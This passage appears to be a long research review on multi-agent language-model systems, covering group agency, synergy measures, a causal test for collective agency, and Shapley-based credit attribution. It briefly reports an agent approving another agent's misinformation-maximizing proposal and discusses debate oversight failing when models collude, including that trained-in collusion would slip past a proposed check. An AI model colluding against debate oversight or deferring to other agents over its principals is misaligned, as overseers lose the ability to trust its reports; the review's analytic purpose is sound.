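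This study has the closest match between solo and group answers, because it compares each agent's belief before the discussion with the same agent's later beliefs on the same question. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because with five agents the equation has 25 free parameters. If they are fitted separately to each question, some of their variation will be noise. The model also cannot describe every discussion, because the result must lie between the lowest and highest initial beliefs, as with a router. The moral ratings that rose from 2 to 5 would therefore fit only if the other copy would have started at 5 or above.

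### Measuring synergy

Influence weights divide an output among the agents. Measures of synergy look for information that the agents carry only in combination. They use mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One of the tests that Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

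where V summarizes the state of the whole group and Xₖ is the output of agent k. The score is positive when the group's present state predicts its next state better than the agents' separate predictions added together.

Suppose V records whether A and B agree. Each agent's answers look like coin tosses, but on half of all days the two agree on every file, and on the other half they disagree on every file. Knowing whether they agree on the current file is therefore enough to predict whether they will agree on the next, which gives 1 bit of information. Neither A's answer nor B's alone helps with this prediction, so S is 1.

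Now suppose A and B always give the same answer and repeat it on every file that day. Let V be this shared answer, which is "yes" on half of all days. The group's state predicts its next state perfectly, but so does each agent's answer on its own, so S is 1 − 2 = −1. Two agents that copy the first speaker can produce this pattern, so the synergy score can be negative even when reading another agent's answer has completely changed what an agent writes. To allow for this, Riedl adds other tests, including one that compares what three agents jointly predict with what the best pair predicts.

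He applied the tests to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent chose a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low, and they never saw one another's guesses. If they all corrected in the same way, the total could swing back and forth, so they had to behave differently from one another to succeed.

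Across 600 groups, a combined test found strong evidence of synergy. But only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the usual threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence applies to the groups as a whole and does not identify any particular group as synergistic. In one condition, Riedl gave the agents personas and told them to consider what the others might do. This made the groups' behavior more predictable from sets of three agents, but the success rate did not change significantly.

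The experiment has no single-agent baseline, and Riedl does not claim that teams outperform single agents. A positive score is evidence that the group's behavior can't be explained one agent at a time, but all the agents and the rules together might still explain it. The score concerns prediction, not causes. The players responded only to shared feedback, so the results don't show what happens when agents read one another's answers.

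### Dispositions to answer given a transcript

A defender of reduction can accept all these findings and reply that B was never simply disposed to answer "no". It is disposed to answer "no" when it speaks first and to repeat the other's answer when it speaks second. The transcript is simply part of B's input. A chain of three agents is then just three such responses:

y₁ = a₁(x)
y₂ = a₂(x, y₁)
y₃ = a₃(x, y₁, y₂)

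This reply preserves the attribution of each step. The office can also test it by sending B a file with an invented "yes" from A and seeing whether B repeats it. In one of the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, an agent proposed a way of ranking news that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent did, although its own ranking method was more balanced. A disposition to approve other agents' proposals would explain this, and the work the second agent did alone would not have revealed that disposition.

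But each disposition then becomes much harder to describe. Suppose A, B and C each speak once, in any order, and exchange only "yes" or "no". For a single file, B could face 13 different situations: one if it speaks first, four if it speaks second and eight if it speaks last. Testing B alone covers one of them. When agents exchange free text, nobody can list all the situations. Reduction to all the agents' views together with the procedure must now also include how each agent would respond to the others, because a table of solo answers no longer determines the output.

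Even full knowledge of these dispositions doesn't explain why a particular transcript arose. A and B have the same conditional dispositions whichever of them answers first, but the office grants the claim in one order and refuses it in the other. B's tendency to repeat the first answer explains why it wrote "yes" after reading a "yes", but it doesn't explain why the answer B read was "yes". In the consultancy, the final writer's disposition may explain how it turned supportive emails into a proposal, but not why the objections never reached it.

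The defender can trace each message back to the agent that wrote it, until only the file, the agents' dispositions and the rules for communication remain. This may completely explain the output of a simple chain, but the explanation includes every agent whose message mattered and the order of the messages.

When agents speak more than once, even a single agent's change of view depends on its partner's dispositions. In the moral discussion, the first copy answered 2, the second read that and answered 3, and the first then moved to 4. Each copy is responsible for its own steps, but the rise from 2 to 5 took steps by both. If the second copy had tended to answer slightly below the last rating instead of slightly above it, the first copy might have stayed near 2, even with the same disposition.

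An engineer could stop the speaking order from deciding claims by changing A's and B's instructions so that neither defers, or by hiding each agent's answer until both have finished. Either change would bring back the agents' disagreement, and the office would again need a rule for settling it.

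## Whether the system is an agent in its own right

When no single agent accounts for an output, it doesn't follow that the system is a further agent with judgments and goals of its own. If the office averages three agents' estimates of an applicant's income, the result may match none of them, but nobody would conclude that the average has a goal. People often say in such cases that the system decided. This may be shorthand for the agents and the selection procedure together, or it may mean that the system is a fourth agent besides A, B and C.

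A system can also behave like an agent when its outputs reduce to those of one member. If the office always follows A and A pursues some goal, the office's behavior is predictable from that goal too.

### Non-redundant realism

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) makes the best-known argument that some groups are agents, defending a position called non-redundant realism. According to *The normative standing of group agents* (2012), this position holds that groups literally have attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, that cannot be analyzed in terms of their members' attitudes. But it also holds that good explanations of what groups do should not posit any force above the attitudes and behavior of individuals.

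The argument has four steps:

1. A group with a purpose has to act on its judgments, and it cannot act effectively on judgments that contradict one another.
2. When questions are linked, a group that settles each one only from its members' answers to that question will often contradict itself, unless it simply copies one member or gives up some other reasonable condition.
3. To stay consistent, the group must therefore let some of its judgments depend on its members' answers to other questions. It will often believe things that few of its members believe.
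4. So facts about the group's beliefs do not readily reduce to facts about individuals, and nobody can predict them from facts about individuals.

The premise-based procedure fits the first three steps. It gives the office a consistent set of answers, and the office grants a claim that two of the three agents would refuse.

List and Pettit contrast their position with an older view, associated with Thomas Hobbes, that a group becomes an agent by authorizing some of its members to speak and act for it. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) explains why Pettit calls this view a redundant realism. The group may be an agent, but any claim about it could be restated as a claim about individuals. If the office always follows A, "the office finds her eligible" means only that A answered "yes" on r.

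A fixed router follows an unchanging rule about which agent is authorized to act for the system in which cases. If B handles self-employed applicants and A handles everyone else, "the office refused her" means that B refused her if she is self-employed and A refused her if she is not. This can be true even if the system has no judgment of its own.

The same holds for the unequal treatment of requests in English and Spanish. That pattern belongs to neither D nor E, but the router's rule and the two agents' dispositions fully explain it, so it does not support non-redundant realism.

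The first step of the argument depends on the group having a purpose. Townsend shows why with three television viewers. One majority wants Olympic diving to replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*, another wants to keep *Game of Thrones*, and a third wants to keep *Mad Men*. Each majority is a different pair of viewers, so no individual is being irrational, and the viewers don't have to act together. The television station has to resolve the contradiction because it has to choose a schedule, and the viewers would have to resolve it if they bought the station.

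A, B and C are more like the viewers than the new owners. They answer questions, and the office has to act on the results. If a developer replaces majority voting with the premise-based procedure, the system's answers become consistent because a person planned them that way. Townsend finds it hard to see how a group of people could decide to start reasoning as a unit unless it was already an agent that could make decisions. Software avoids this puzzle because the developer makes the change from outside. But the developer's goals may then already explain why the answers fit together, which weakens the evidence for a further agent.

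### Objections to the inference

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Even if few members believe what the group believes, the group's belief may still consist of its members' weaker attitudes to the same proposition. For example, most members of a hiring committee may doubt that a candidate is the best, but all may agree to treat her as the committee's choice. The committee's position then depends on what each member accepts for the committee's purposes, which is a fact about individuals.

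In the benefit office, B might have instructions to treat recorded findings as settled. It would then write letters and calculate payments on the basis that the applicant is eligible, even though it would answer "no" if asked for its own view. The office's "yes" would correspond to B's disposition to act on that finding. In many systems, though, a short program computes the result and no agent reads it, so no agent accepts it even in this weaker sense.

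The objection to the inference still holds in that case, because the output also has a simple description that mentions only the agents and the rule. Under the premise-based procedure, the office answers "yes" on r exactly when at least two agents accept p and at least two accept q. Whether this description counts as a ready reduction depends on how strictly one reads "readily", but it is short enough for an engineer to use.

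*How to Be a Redundant Realist* also calls the claim that group facts are unpredictable either false or uncontroversial. In the office example, anyone who knows the whole table and the procedure can predict the group's answer on r, so the claim is false if it covers people with that information. Someone who knows only the agents' answers on r may be unable to predict the group's, but few defenders of reduction would deny that.

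List and Pettit assume that a group's real judgments are consistent, and infer that a simple rule, such as majority voting, can't always produce them. Another objection is that a group's judgments are whatever its rule produces, even when they are inconsistent. On this view, the aggregation results show that groups, unlike individuals, need not be rational. An office that takes a majority vote on every question would then hold contradictory judgments about the applicant. This view suits software well, because the code always determines the output and nobody has to guess which rule the system is following.

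In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List accepts that the members' attitudes may determine the group's attitudes. Restating his interpretation of the aggregation results, he argues that they show this dependence is holistic, so determination does not imply reducibility. This answers anyone who thinks determination alone is enough for reduction. It doesn't answer the objection about weaker attitudes, which proposes a specific way to reduce the group's belief.

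His main argument for group agency in the same paper avoids the problem because it doesn't need the aggregation results. The first premise is that we can explain the behavior of certain organized groups only by treating them as agents. The second is that if we can't explain something's behavior without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Economists model firms as profit-maximizers, for instance, and political scientists modeled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as players in a game. List doesn't count pedestrians on a street, or even workers who go on strike together, as group agents, because we can explain what they do by treating each person as an agent.

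This argument is harder to dismiss, but it gives little support for calling a system with a fixed router an agent. The router's rule and the chosen agent's dispositions explain each decision, so an engineer doesn't need to ascribe a goal to the system. The case would be stronger for a system that kept reaching the same result by different means as its circumstances changed.

### Artificial systems as agents

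According to List, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to pursue what it wants based on how it represents things. He believes both organized groups and some AI systems meet these conditions. He describes group agents as a special case of AI systems, whose hardware is social instead of electronic. Simpler systems may be better understood as advanced tools.

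The benefit system has something like the first kind of state if it stores its findings about applicants and uses them later. The second kind is harder to find. A developer may have chosen majority voting to reduce errors, but nothing in the program that counts the votes represents that goal.

List also argues that the actions of an autonomous AI system do not reduce to those of the humans who made it. He has no impossibility theorem for this case and says he doesn't need one. Unlike a group's members, who make up the group, these humans cause the system to exist, much as parents cause a child to exist, and their attitudes don't make up the system's attitudes.

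This difference matters for multi-agent systems because A, B and C are parts of the benefit system, as employees are parts of a firm. List's reason for separating an AI system from its designers is therefore not a reason to separate the system from its component agents. In that respect, a multi-agent system is closer to his corporate case, so the objections to the aggregation argument apply again.

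Being an agent in List's sense is also not enough for moral responsibility. He tentatively allows that some artificial systems could become responsible agents. He suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability. People who operate, authorize or design a system keep whatever responsibility comes with those roles, so the office would still have to explain a refusal even if the benefit system were called an agent.

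### A causal test for collective agency

List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency. He contrasts this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that anything we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent is an agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn an approach like Dennett's into a mathematical test. They count a group as a collective agent if a model with one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts how the group responds to deliberate changes to parts of the system (interventions).

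The test compares a detailed model, which contains every member, with a simpler model, which contains one agent in their place. It needs two translations. One, written τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. The other, ω, does the same for interventions. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

τ(outcome of the detailed model after y) = outcome of the simple model after ω(y)

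where both sides must have the same probability distribution. An engineer should get the same prediction by changing the real components and summarizing the result as by making the corresponding change in the one-agent model. Prediction of ordinary behavior isn't enough, because two models can agree about everything the system normally does and disagree about what it would do after a change.

The framework separates an agent's decisions from its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does. A component is an agent with a certain goal if its policy suits that goal whatever the rest of the system is like. In the main version, the policy must always be the best one available, given the other policies in the system. By that definition alone, a stone is an agent indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy would differ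 between at least two sets of circumstances.

The first example is the actor–critic method, a common way of training software by trial and error. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, and the critic's score depends on how accurate that prediction is, so neither score is the reward itself.

In a benefit-office version, the actor chooses between a short and a long letter, and the reward is a resolved case. The short letter leads 30% of applicants to phone and the long letter leads 60% to phone, while the rest write back. The office resolves 90% of cases by phone and 20% by mail. An accurate critic predicts:

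- Short letter: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- Long letter: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The actor chooses the long letter. If the office reorganizes its staff so that the two success rates swap, the predictions become 0.69 for the short letter and 0.48 for the long one, and the actor switches. A single agent trying to resolve as many cases as possible would make the same choice as the actor both before and after the reorganization. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this one-agent model, which omits the critic, is valid for their version of the example.

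The result explains why a standard method for reading incentives from a causal diagram misses an incentive in this system. The actor and critic together choose letters for their effect on whether applicants phone, which is the step between the action and the reward. The method suggests that neither has a reason to influence that step, because the incentive appears only when we treat the two as one agent.

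The proof covers changes to the actor's choice, to the effects of each action and to the rewards, but it has no translation for a change to the critic. If an engineer froze the critic's predictions before the reorganization, the actor would keep choosing the long letter, and the office would resolve 48% of cases instead of 69%. A model of the pair as a single agent aiming to resolve cases would not predict this. Whether the pair counts as a collective agent therefore depends on which interventions the test includes.

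Sharing a goal is not enough for collective agency either. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by changing alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair would do the same if each member assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, so whether the pair counts as a collective agent also depends on how its members reason about each other.

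### Five countries that vote on pollution

An exact match between the two models is rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a one-agent model can come. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country used a voting procedure to set its pollution level, q. A citizen's satisfaction was

aq − bq² − dQ²

where Q is the total pollution of all five countries and a, b and d differ between citizens. Each citizen thus benefits from some pollution at home but dislikes too much of it, and dislikes pollution in the world as a whole.

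The interventions lowered the citizens' values of a by different amounts, as a tax or a public campaign might. The one-agent model gave each country a single satisfaction function of the same form, as if the country were one large citizen. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the country's, and was tested on 500 others. A baseline ignored the interventions and always predicted the original pollution levels, or their average when the procedure involved chance.

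| Voting procedure | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, and payments make honesty their best strategy. The country then chooses the level that maximizes its citizens' total satisfaction. A sum of functions of the form above has the same form, so the country behaves exactly like one agent. Since the one-agent model is exact, the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

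The median vote has no such guarantee, so its 88.6% is more informative. A change in preferences can put a different citizen in the middle, so no fixed citizen decides the outcome, but a one-agent model still predicts the country's responses well. This is the study's clearest case of a group that behaves much like a single agent without reducing to one member. The setting was favorable, though, because the simulated citizens were already consistent maximizers with similar preferences, and each country had about 100 or more of them. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it contains no language models.

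A random dictator is a citizen chosen at random whose preferences set the country's policy. The negative figure in the last row means the one-agent model predicted worse than a baseline that ignored the interventions. So the network did not learn a useful way to treat these countries as single agents.

Much of the error probably comes from the lottery, because nobody can predict one country's pollution precisely without knowing which citizen was picked. The baseline's error was nearly four times as large under this procedure as under the other two, although the interventions came from the same distribution. The network did worse than the baseline, which suggests that it also learned some of this noise, so the figure of −9.3% reflects the training as much as the countries and does not mean a negative amount of agency.

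There is reason to expect failure even with perfect training. An agent with one fixed satisfaction function of this kind has a single best pollution level, so it has no reason to pick at random from a range of levels. A random dictator produces such a range, so the two distributions can't match.

The result doesn't count against dictatorship in general. If the same citizen always decides, the country's satisfaction function is that citizen's, which already has the right form. The study's equations imply that the one-agent model would then be exact, with the translation ignoring everyone except the dictator. In the benefit office, "always follow A" would likewise pass the test whenever A passed it alone, while "follow an agent drawn at random" might not. A group with a fixed spokesman is therefore a collective agent by the causal test but a redundant one by List and Pettit's standard, because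 the causal test detects only whether the group behaves like one agent, not whether that agent is anything new.

### Frozen agents behind a fixed router

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result (Proposition 16) that rules out collective agency in some systems without any experiment. If every member of a group has a policy that stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the system, then a valid one-agent model of the group can't contain a non-trivial agent. The result assumes that every possible change in the one-agent model corresponds to some change in the detailed model, and that the translation between the models doesn't merge situations the supposed agent could tell apart.

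The proof compares any two sets of circumstances in the simple model, each produced by changing the detailed model. Because the members' policies don't react, the group responds to each input with the same probabilities in both cases. The one-agent model must reproduce those probabilities, so its agent has the same policy in both. A non-trivial agent's policy would differ between at least two sets of circumstances, so this agent is trivial.

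Most deployed language models have frozen weights, meaning that their developers have stopped training them. If the router and the instructions for A and B are also fixed, every part of the system meets the proposition's main condition. If the government made wrongful grants ten times as costly to the office, the router would still send self-employed applicants to B, and B would still read their payslips the same way. Under this description, the system is not a non-trivial agent.

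This conclusion holds even if the decisions vary from file to file, since one unchanging policy can give different answers to different inputs. It also holds if frozen agents read one another's messages, since a message may change what B writes but not B's policy for responding to messages.

The same reasoning applies to a single frozen model. Its policy doesn't change in response to the new cost of wrongful grants, so it fails the definition of a non-trivial agent even without the proposition. This result therefore can't be used to show that the benefit system is merely a collection of agents, because it implies that A, B and C lack the same kind of agency.

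Whether B or the whole system counts as an agent can depend on whether we treat information about consequences as part of the input. Suppose the office adds a memo about the new cost to every file, and B then refuses more claims. If the memo is part of the input, B has one policy that covers files with memos attached, and that policy hasn't changed. If we instead treat the memo as part of B's circumstances and look only at its policy for applicants' files, that policy has changed. Under the second description, B might be a non-trivial agent, and so might the whole system.

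The other choice is what period the causal model covers. Different rewards during training would have given B a different policy. B's policy therefore responds to its circumstances if the model includes training, but is fixed if the model starts after deployment. The actor–critic pair passes the test because the model of it includes the process by which both components adjust.

These choices matter for debate, a method for supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a judge can find the truth. The method fails if the models collude. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help show that the two don't form a collective agent with some other goal. But two frozen models that had learned to collude during training would also have unchanging policies, so the proposition would rule out a non-trivial agent after deployment even though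 the models were still colluding.

### Routers that learn from feedback

The proposition no longer applies if the router is trained while the system is in use, because the router's policy then reacts to results, even if A, B and C remain frozen. So the proposition doesn't rule out collective agency here, but the system counts as an agent only if it also responds to interventions as a single agent with a particular goal would.

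The office could run that test on the router that learns to reduce complaints. Suppose 100 requests arrive in English and 100 in Spanish, and the office can grant only half of them. After a refusal, 40% of people who wrote in English complain, compared with 10% of those who wrote in Spanish. Sending the Spanish requests to E, which refuses everyone, produces 10 complaints, while sending the English ones produces 40. A model that treats the system as one agent minimizing complaints therefore predicts that the Spanish requests will go to E.

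If an advice center then helps people who write in Spanish with their appeals, and their complaint rate rises to 60%, the model predicts that the refusals will move to the English requests. It also predicts that the router will reverse its assignments if the office swaps D and E. If the router behaved as predicted in these and similar cases, the office would have good reason to describe the system as aiming at fewer complaints.

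It might not follow them. While every English request goes to D, the router gets no data on how those applicants react to refusals. Unless the router sometimes tries the alternative during training, it may keep sending Spanish requests to E after that has become the worse choice. The one-agent model would then predict the system's normal behavior but not its behavior after the intervention.

Even if the system passed, the goal might belong only to the router and its training, with D and E as instruments. Saying that the whole system wants fewer complaints would then add little to saying that the router does.

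The actor–critic example suggests a design in which neither component has the goal. The office could train the router to choose the agent that a checking program rates highest, and train the checking program to predict complaints accurately and base its ratings on those predictions. The router would be scored only on the ratings, and the checking program only on its accuracy. Neither would be rewarded for reducing complaints, but together they would tend to reduce them.

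## Measuring how much each agent contributes

Developers of a multi-agent system have to decide which components are worth running. The benefit office, for example, might want to know how much accuracy it would lose without B. This loss is an average over many files, so assigning blame for a single failure requires different methods.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Let v(S) be the system's score, such as the share of tasks it completes, when only the components in the set S take part. Let N be the full set. The leave-one-out score of component i is

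v(N) − v(N without i)

If removing B lowers the office's accuracy by four percentage points, B's leave-one-out score is 0.04.

Leave-one-out scoring fails when agents duplicate one another. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Without any one of them, the system still gets 14 points, so each agent's leave-one-out score is zero.

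The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by adding the components one at a time. For every possible order, we record how much the score rises when component i joins, and then take the average:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and n is the number of components. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With the three identical agents, whichever joins first adds 14 points and the others add nothing. Each agent comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 14/3, or about 4.67.

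*AgentSHAP* (2025) lists the axioms that only this formula satisfies in full. The values add up to the system's whole score, interchangeable components get equal values, a component that never changes the score gets zero, and a component's value for the sum of two measures of success is the sum of its values for each. *AgentSHAP* applies the formula to the tools of a single agent, such as a search engine, rather than to several agents. The formula works for any set of components, so a developer can also include a router.

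However, a single number per agent cannot describe everything about a team. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that such numbers add up to the right score for every group only if the agents never interact, meaning that each adds the same amount whoever else is present. For example, any two of the identical agents score 14 points together, but their Shapley values add up to only 9.33.

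### How much credit a router gets

In a new example, half of the queries concern mathematics and half concern law. Agent A solves 90% of the mathematics queries and 30% of the law queries, while agent B solves 40% of the mathematics queries and 80% of the law queries. A router, R, sends mathematics to A and law to B, so the system solves 85% of all queries.

To calculate Shapley values for R, A and B, we have to decide what the system does when one of them is absent. Under one convention, an absent agent's queries fail, and a system without R does nothing. Under another, if A or B is absent, the other answers every query, and if only R is absent, A answers every query.

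| Components present | Score if absence causes failure | Score if the others fill in |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.60 |
| R and A | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| R and B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| R, A and B | 0.85 | 0.85 |

There are six possible orders. Under the first convention, R adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 0.45 when only A comes before it, 0.40 when only B does, and 0.85 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 0.425. Under the second convention, R adds 0.25 when it comes last and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.083.

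| Method | R | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, absence causes failure | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.200 |
| Shapley value, the others fill in | 0.083 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Leave-one-out, absence causes failure | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Leave-one-out, the others fill in | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The router's share of the Shapley values falls from half to about a tenth when only the convention for treating an absent agent changes and R, A and B behave as before. Leave-one-out scores depend on this convention just as much.

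Either convention can be reasonable. The first accurately describes a system in which queries can reach the agents only through R, but it gives R much of its credit for connecting queries to the agents at all, which a much simpler program could do. The second comes closer to measuring the quality of R's choices. Choosing between A and B at random would also solve 60% of the queries, so the extra 0.25 comes from matching each query to the right agent.

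The benefit office would face a similar choice even without a router. If it removed B from the original committee, A would vote "yes" on eligibility and C would vote "no". The office's method of breaking the tie would then determine whether B's absence changed the verdict.

*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the first convention in a system that trades stocks. Three agents analyze the market, three more turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader makes the decision. Each team of agents is scored by its Sharpe ratio, which is the portfolio's return above the risk-free rate relative to how much its returns vary. Teams that cannot produce a decision score zero. Skipping those teams and reusing intermediate results cut the number of model calls by over 80%. But half of all possible teams lack the trader and therefore score zero,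 so part of the trader's credit comes from its position at the end of the chain rather than its skill at trading.

Ben-Gal and Tong describe an alternative to removal, which they call retention. It averages over the answers an agent would normally give instead of deleting the agent. This works even for a chain of agents that would stop without one of its middle agents. They regard the choice between removal and retention as a modeling decision. They treat the router as a fixed mechanism, so it gets no score of its own.

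In one example, an agent writes most of the answers but contributes nothing. Two agents both have the correct answer to a question, and the router picks the first agent's answer 80% of the time. If the system rewards an agent whenever the router picks its correct answer, the first agent earns 0.8 on average. But its contribution, measured by removing it, is zero, because the second agent would still answer correctly. If only the second agent is right, removing the first raises the system's expected accuracy from 0.2 to 1, so the first agent's contribution is −0.8.

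An agent can also contribute to answers it doesn't write. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes agents that bid for tasks by proposing strategies, which a jury of agents then scores. The largest model helped the system by judging the bids, even when the system saved money by giving the task to a smaller model.

### Four ways to change an agent

In the first large comparison of these choices, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, treat a contribution score as the result of three decisions: what to measure, how to change the agent, and which combinations of other changes to average over. They gave four or five agents specialized roles and connected them in four ways, which they took from Kim and colleagues:

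- Independent: the agents work separately, and the system returns the first successful attempt.
- Decentralized: the agents share their findings with one another after each round.
- Centralized: an additional agent acts as orchestrator and writes the final answer.
- Hybrid: the orchestrator does the same job, but the other agents can also exchange messages.

The tasks came from four benchmarks covering crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench). In the main experiments, every agent ran on GPT-5.4. Lu and colleagues then compared four interventions:

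- Removal deletes the agent and runs the system again.
- Imagined removal asks a language-model judge to predict from the original run how the system would have done without the agent.
- Model replacement puts a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, in the same role with the same instructions and tools.
- Prompt optimization keeps the model but gives it instructions that an automatic procedure has rewritten.

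The orchestrator's measured importance depended greatly on whether Lu and colleagues removed it or replaced its model. In every centralized and hybrid system, removing it did more harm than removing any other agent, with a Shapley value equivalent to a loss of 0.16 to 0.34 in the success rate. Replacing its model had an effect between a loss of 0.04 and a gain of 0.03. The systems needed an orchestrator, but it mattered little which of the two models filled the role. Lu and colleagues warn that scoring a system that cannot run as zero may confuse an agent's work on the task with its role in keeping the system running.

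The programming team also shows that an agent can be indispensable yet gain little from prompt optimization. Only the Coder could edit the program, and removing that agent lowered the score by 0.62 when the agents worked independently. Rewriting its instructions raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.03.

Lu and colleagues also measured how evenly each intervention spread importance among the agents, on a scale where 0 means one agent gets all of it and 1 means all get the same amount. In the centralized PlanCraft system, the score was 0.58 for removal, 0.81 for prompt optimization and 0.93 for model replacement.

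### Can a judge imagine the removal?

Imagined removal is cheap because nobody has to run the system again. Calculating the Shapley values for all four PlanCraft systems cost about $27 with a judge and $705 with real removals. But the judges' predictions were wrong for 30% to 52% of PlanCraft tasks, usually by predicting success when the smaller team failed.

The table compares the judges' scores for each possible PlanCraft team with the scores measured by actually removing agents. Each cell gives R² followed by the rank correlation. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and a negative value means the judge did worse than giving every team the average score. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge put the teams in the right order.

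| System | GPT-5.4 as judge | GPT-5-mini as judge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −17.90 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.47 | −0.77 / 0.43 | −1.05 / 0.47 |
| Decentralized | −10.21 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.72 | −1.12 / 0.56 | −2.03 / 0.52 |
| Centralized | −39.48 / 0.67 | −15.61 / 0.74 | −21.46 / 0.69 | −11.93 / 0.80 |
| Hybrid | −7.79 / −0.06 | −2.16 / −0.08 | −2.16 / 0.01 | −0.99 / 0.14 |

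The more capable GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5-mini on most of these measures. Asking the judge to revise its prediction, or taking the majority of three predictions, didn't reliably help either.

Even real removals give somewhat different results when repeated, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 between runs. In the centralized system, the judges came fairly close to that range. They put the teams in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated how well the teams would do. In the hybrid system, they could hardly rank the teams at all. The judges did best with the independent programming agents (R² between 0.79 and 0.96), where they only had to notice that a team without the Coder could not write a program.

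### What leave-one-out saves

With five agents, leave-one-out requires six versions of the system: the full team and five teams with one agent missing. An exact Shapley calculation requires 31, one for every possible non-empty team. Across the benchmarks and interventions, leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens, the units of text that language-model companies charge for.

The two methods usually ranked the agents similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 for removal and about 0.65 for model replacement. Much of the agreement comes from agents the system cannot work without, which any method will rank at the top. When Lu and colleagues kept those agents in every team, the correlation for the other agents fell by 0.11 on average.

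The methods differed most on WorkBench, where two of the five agents had the same role. Removing any one agent from the full team made almost no difference in most cases, so most agents had nearly equal leave-one-out scores. The rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values was 0.50 in the independent system and 0.10 in the decentralized one.

Lu and colleagues also tested two variants of the Shapley value. The Owen value divides the agents into groups and considers only orders in which the members of each group join one after another. The Myerson value accounts for which agents can communicate, so a team that splits into disconnected parts is credited only with the sum of what the parts achieve separately. Both variants usually ranked the agents much as the Shapley value did.

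Developers need to know whether a ranking that takes more computation leads to better decisions. Lu and colleagues changed the agents in the order that each method recommended and averaged the success rate over every stage. A typical average was 0.38, and leave-one-out's was only 0.004 below the Shapley value's.

Matching the measurement to the intended change made more difference. Xia and colleagues compute Shapley values by removing agents, then improve the instructions of the agent that contributes least. When Lu and colleagues applied this method to one agent per system, average success was 44.2%. When they chose the agent by how much new instructions helped, average success was 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with the Shapley value. They chose the agents and tested the result on separate tasks, so the improvement doesn't come just from selecting lucky scores.

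Lu and colleagues conclude that an agent's importance depends on the intervention used to measure it. Removing an agent measures how much the system needs an agent in a given role, while replacing its model measures how much it matters which model fills that role. The effect of replacement also depends on the substitute. When they used Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, it did almost nothing useful, so replacing an agent had much the same effect as removing it.

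### Accuracy and ethics in a medical system

The choice of what to measure can also reverse a ranking. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical team in which a triage agent assigns each case to specialists, a lead physician summarizes their discussion, one reviewer records their reasoning and another checks the result for safety. All the agents originally ran on GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues replaced it with Qwen 3.5 (27B) in one role at a time and scored the system on medical exam questions and medical ethics questions.

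The agents whose original model helped most with diagnosis tended to help least with ethics. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement. Replacing the safety reviewer's model, by contrast, lowered the ethics score by 0.08 and accuracy by 0.01.

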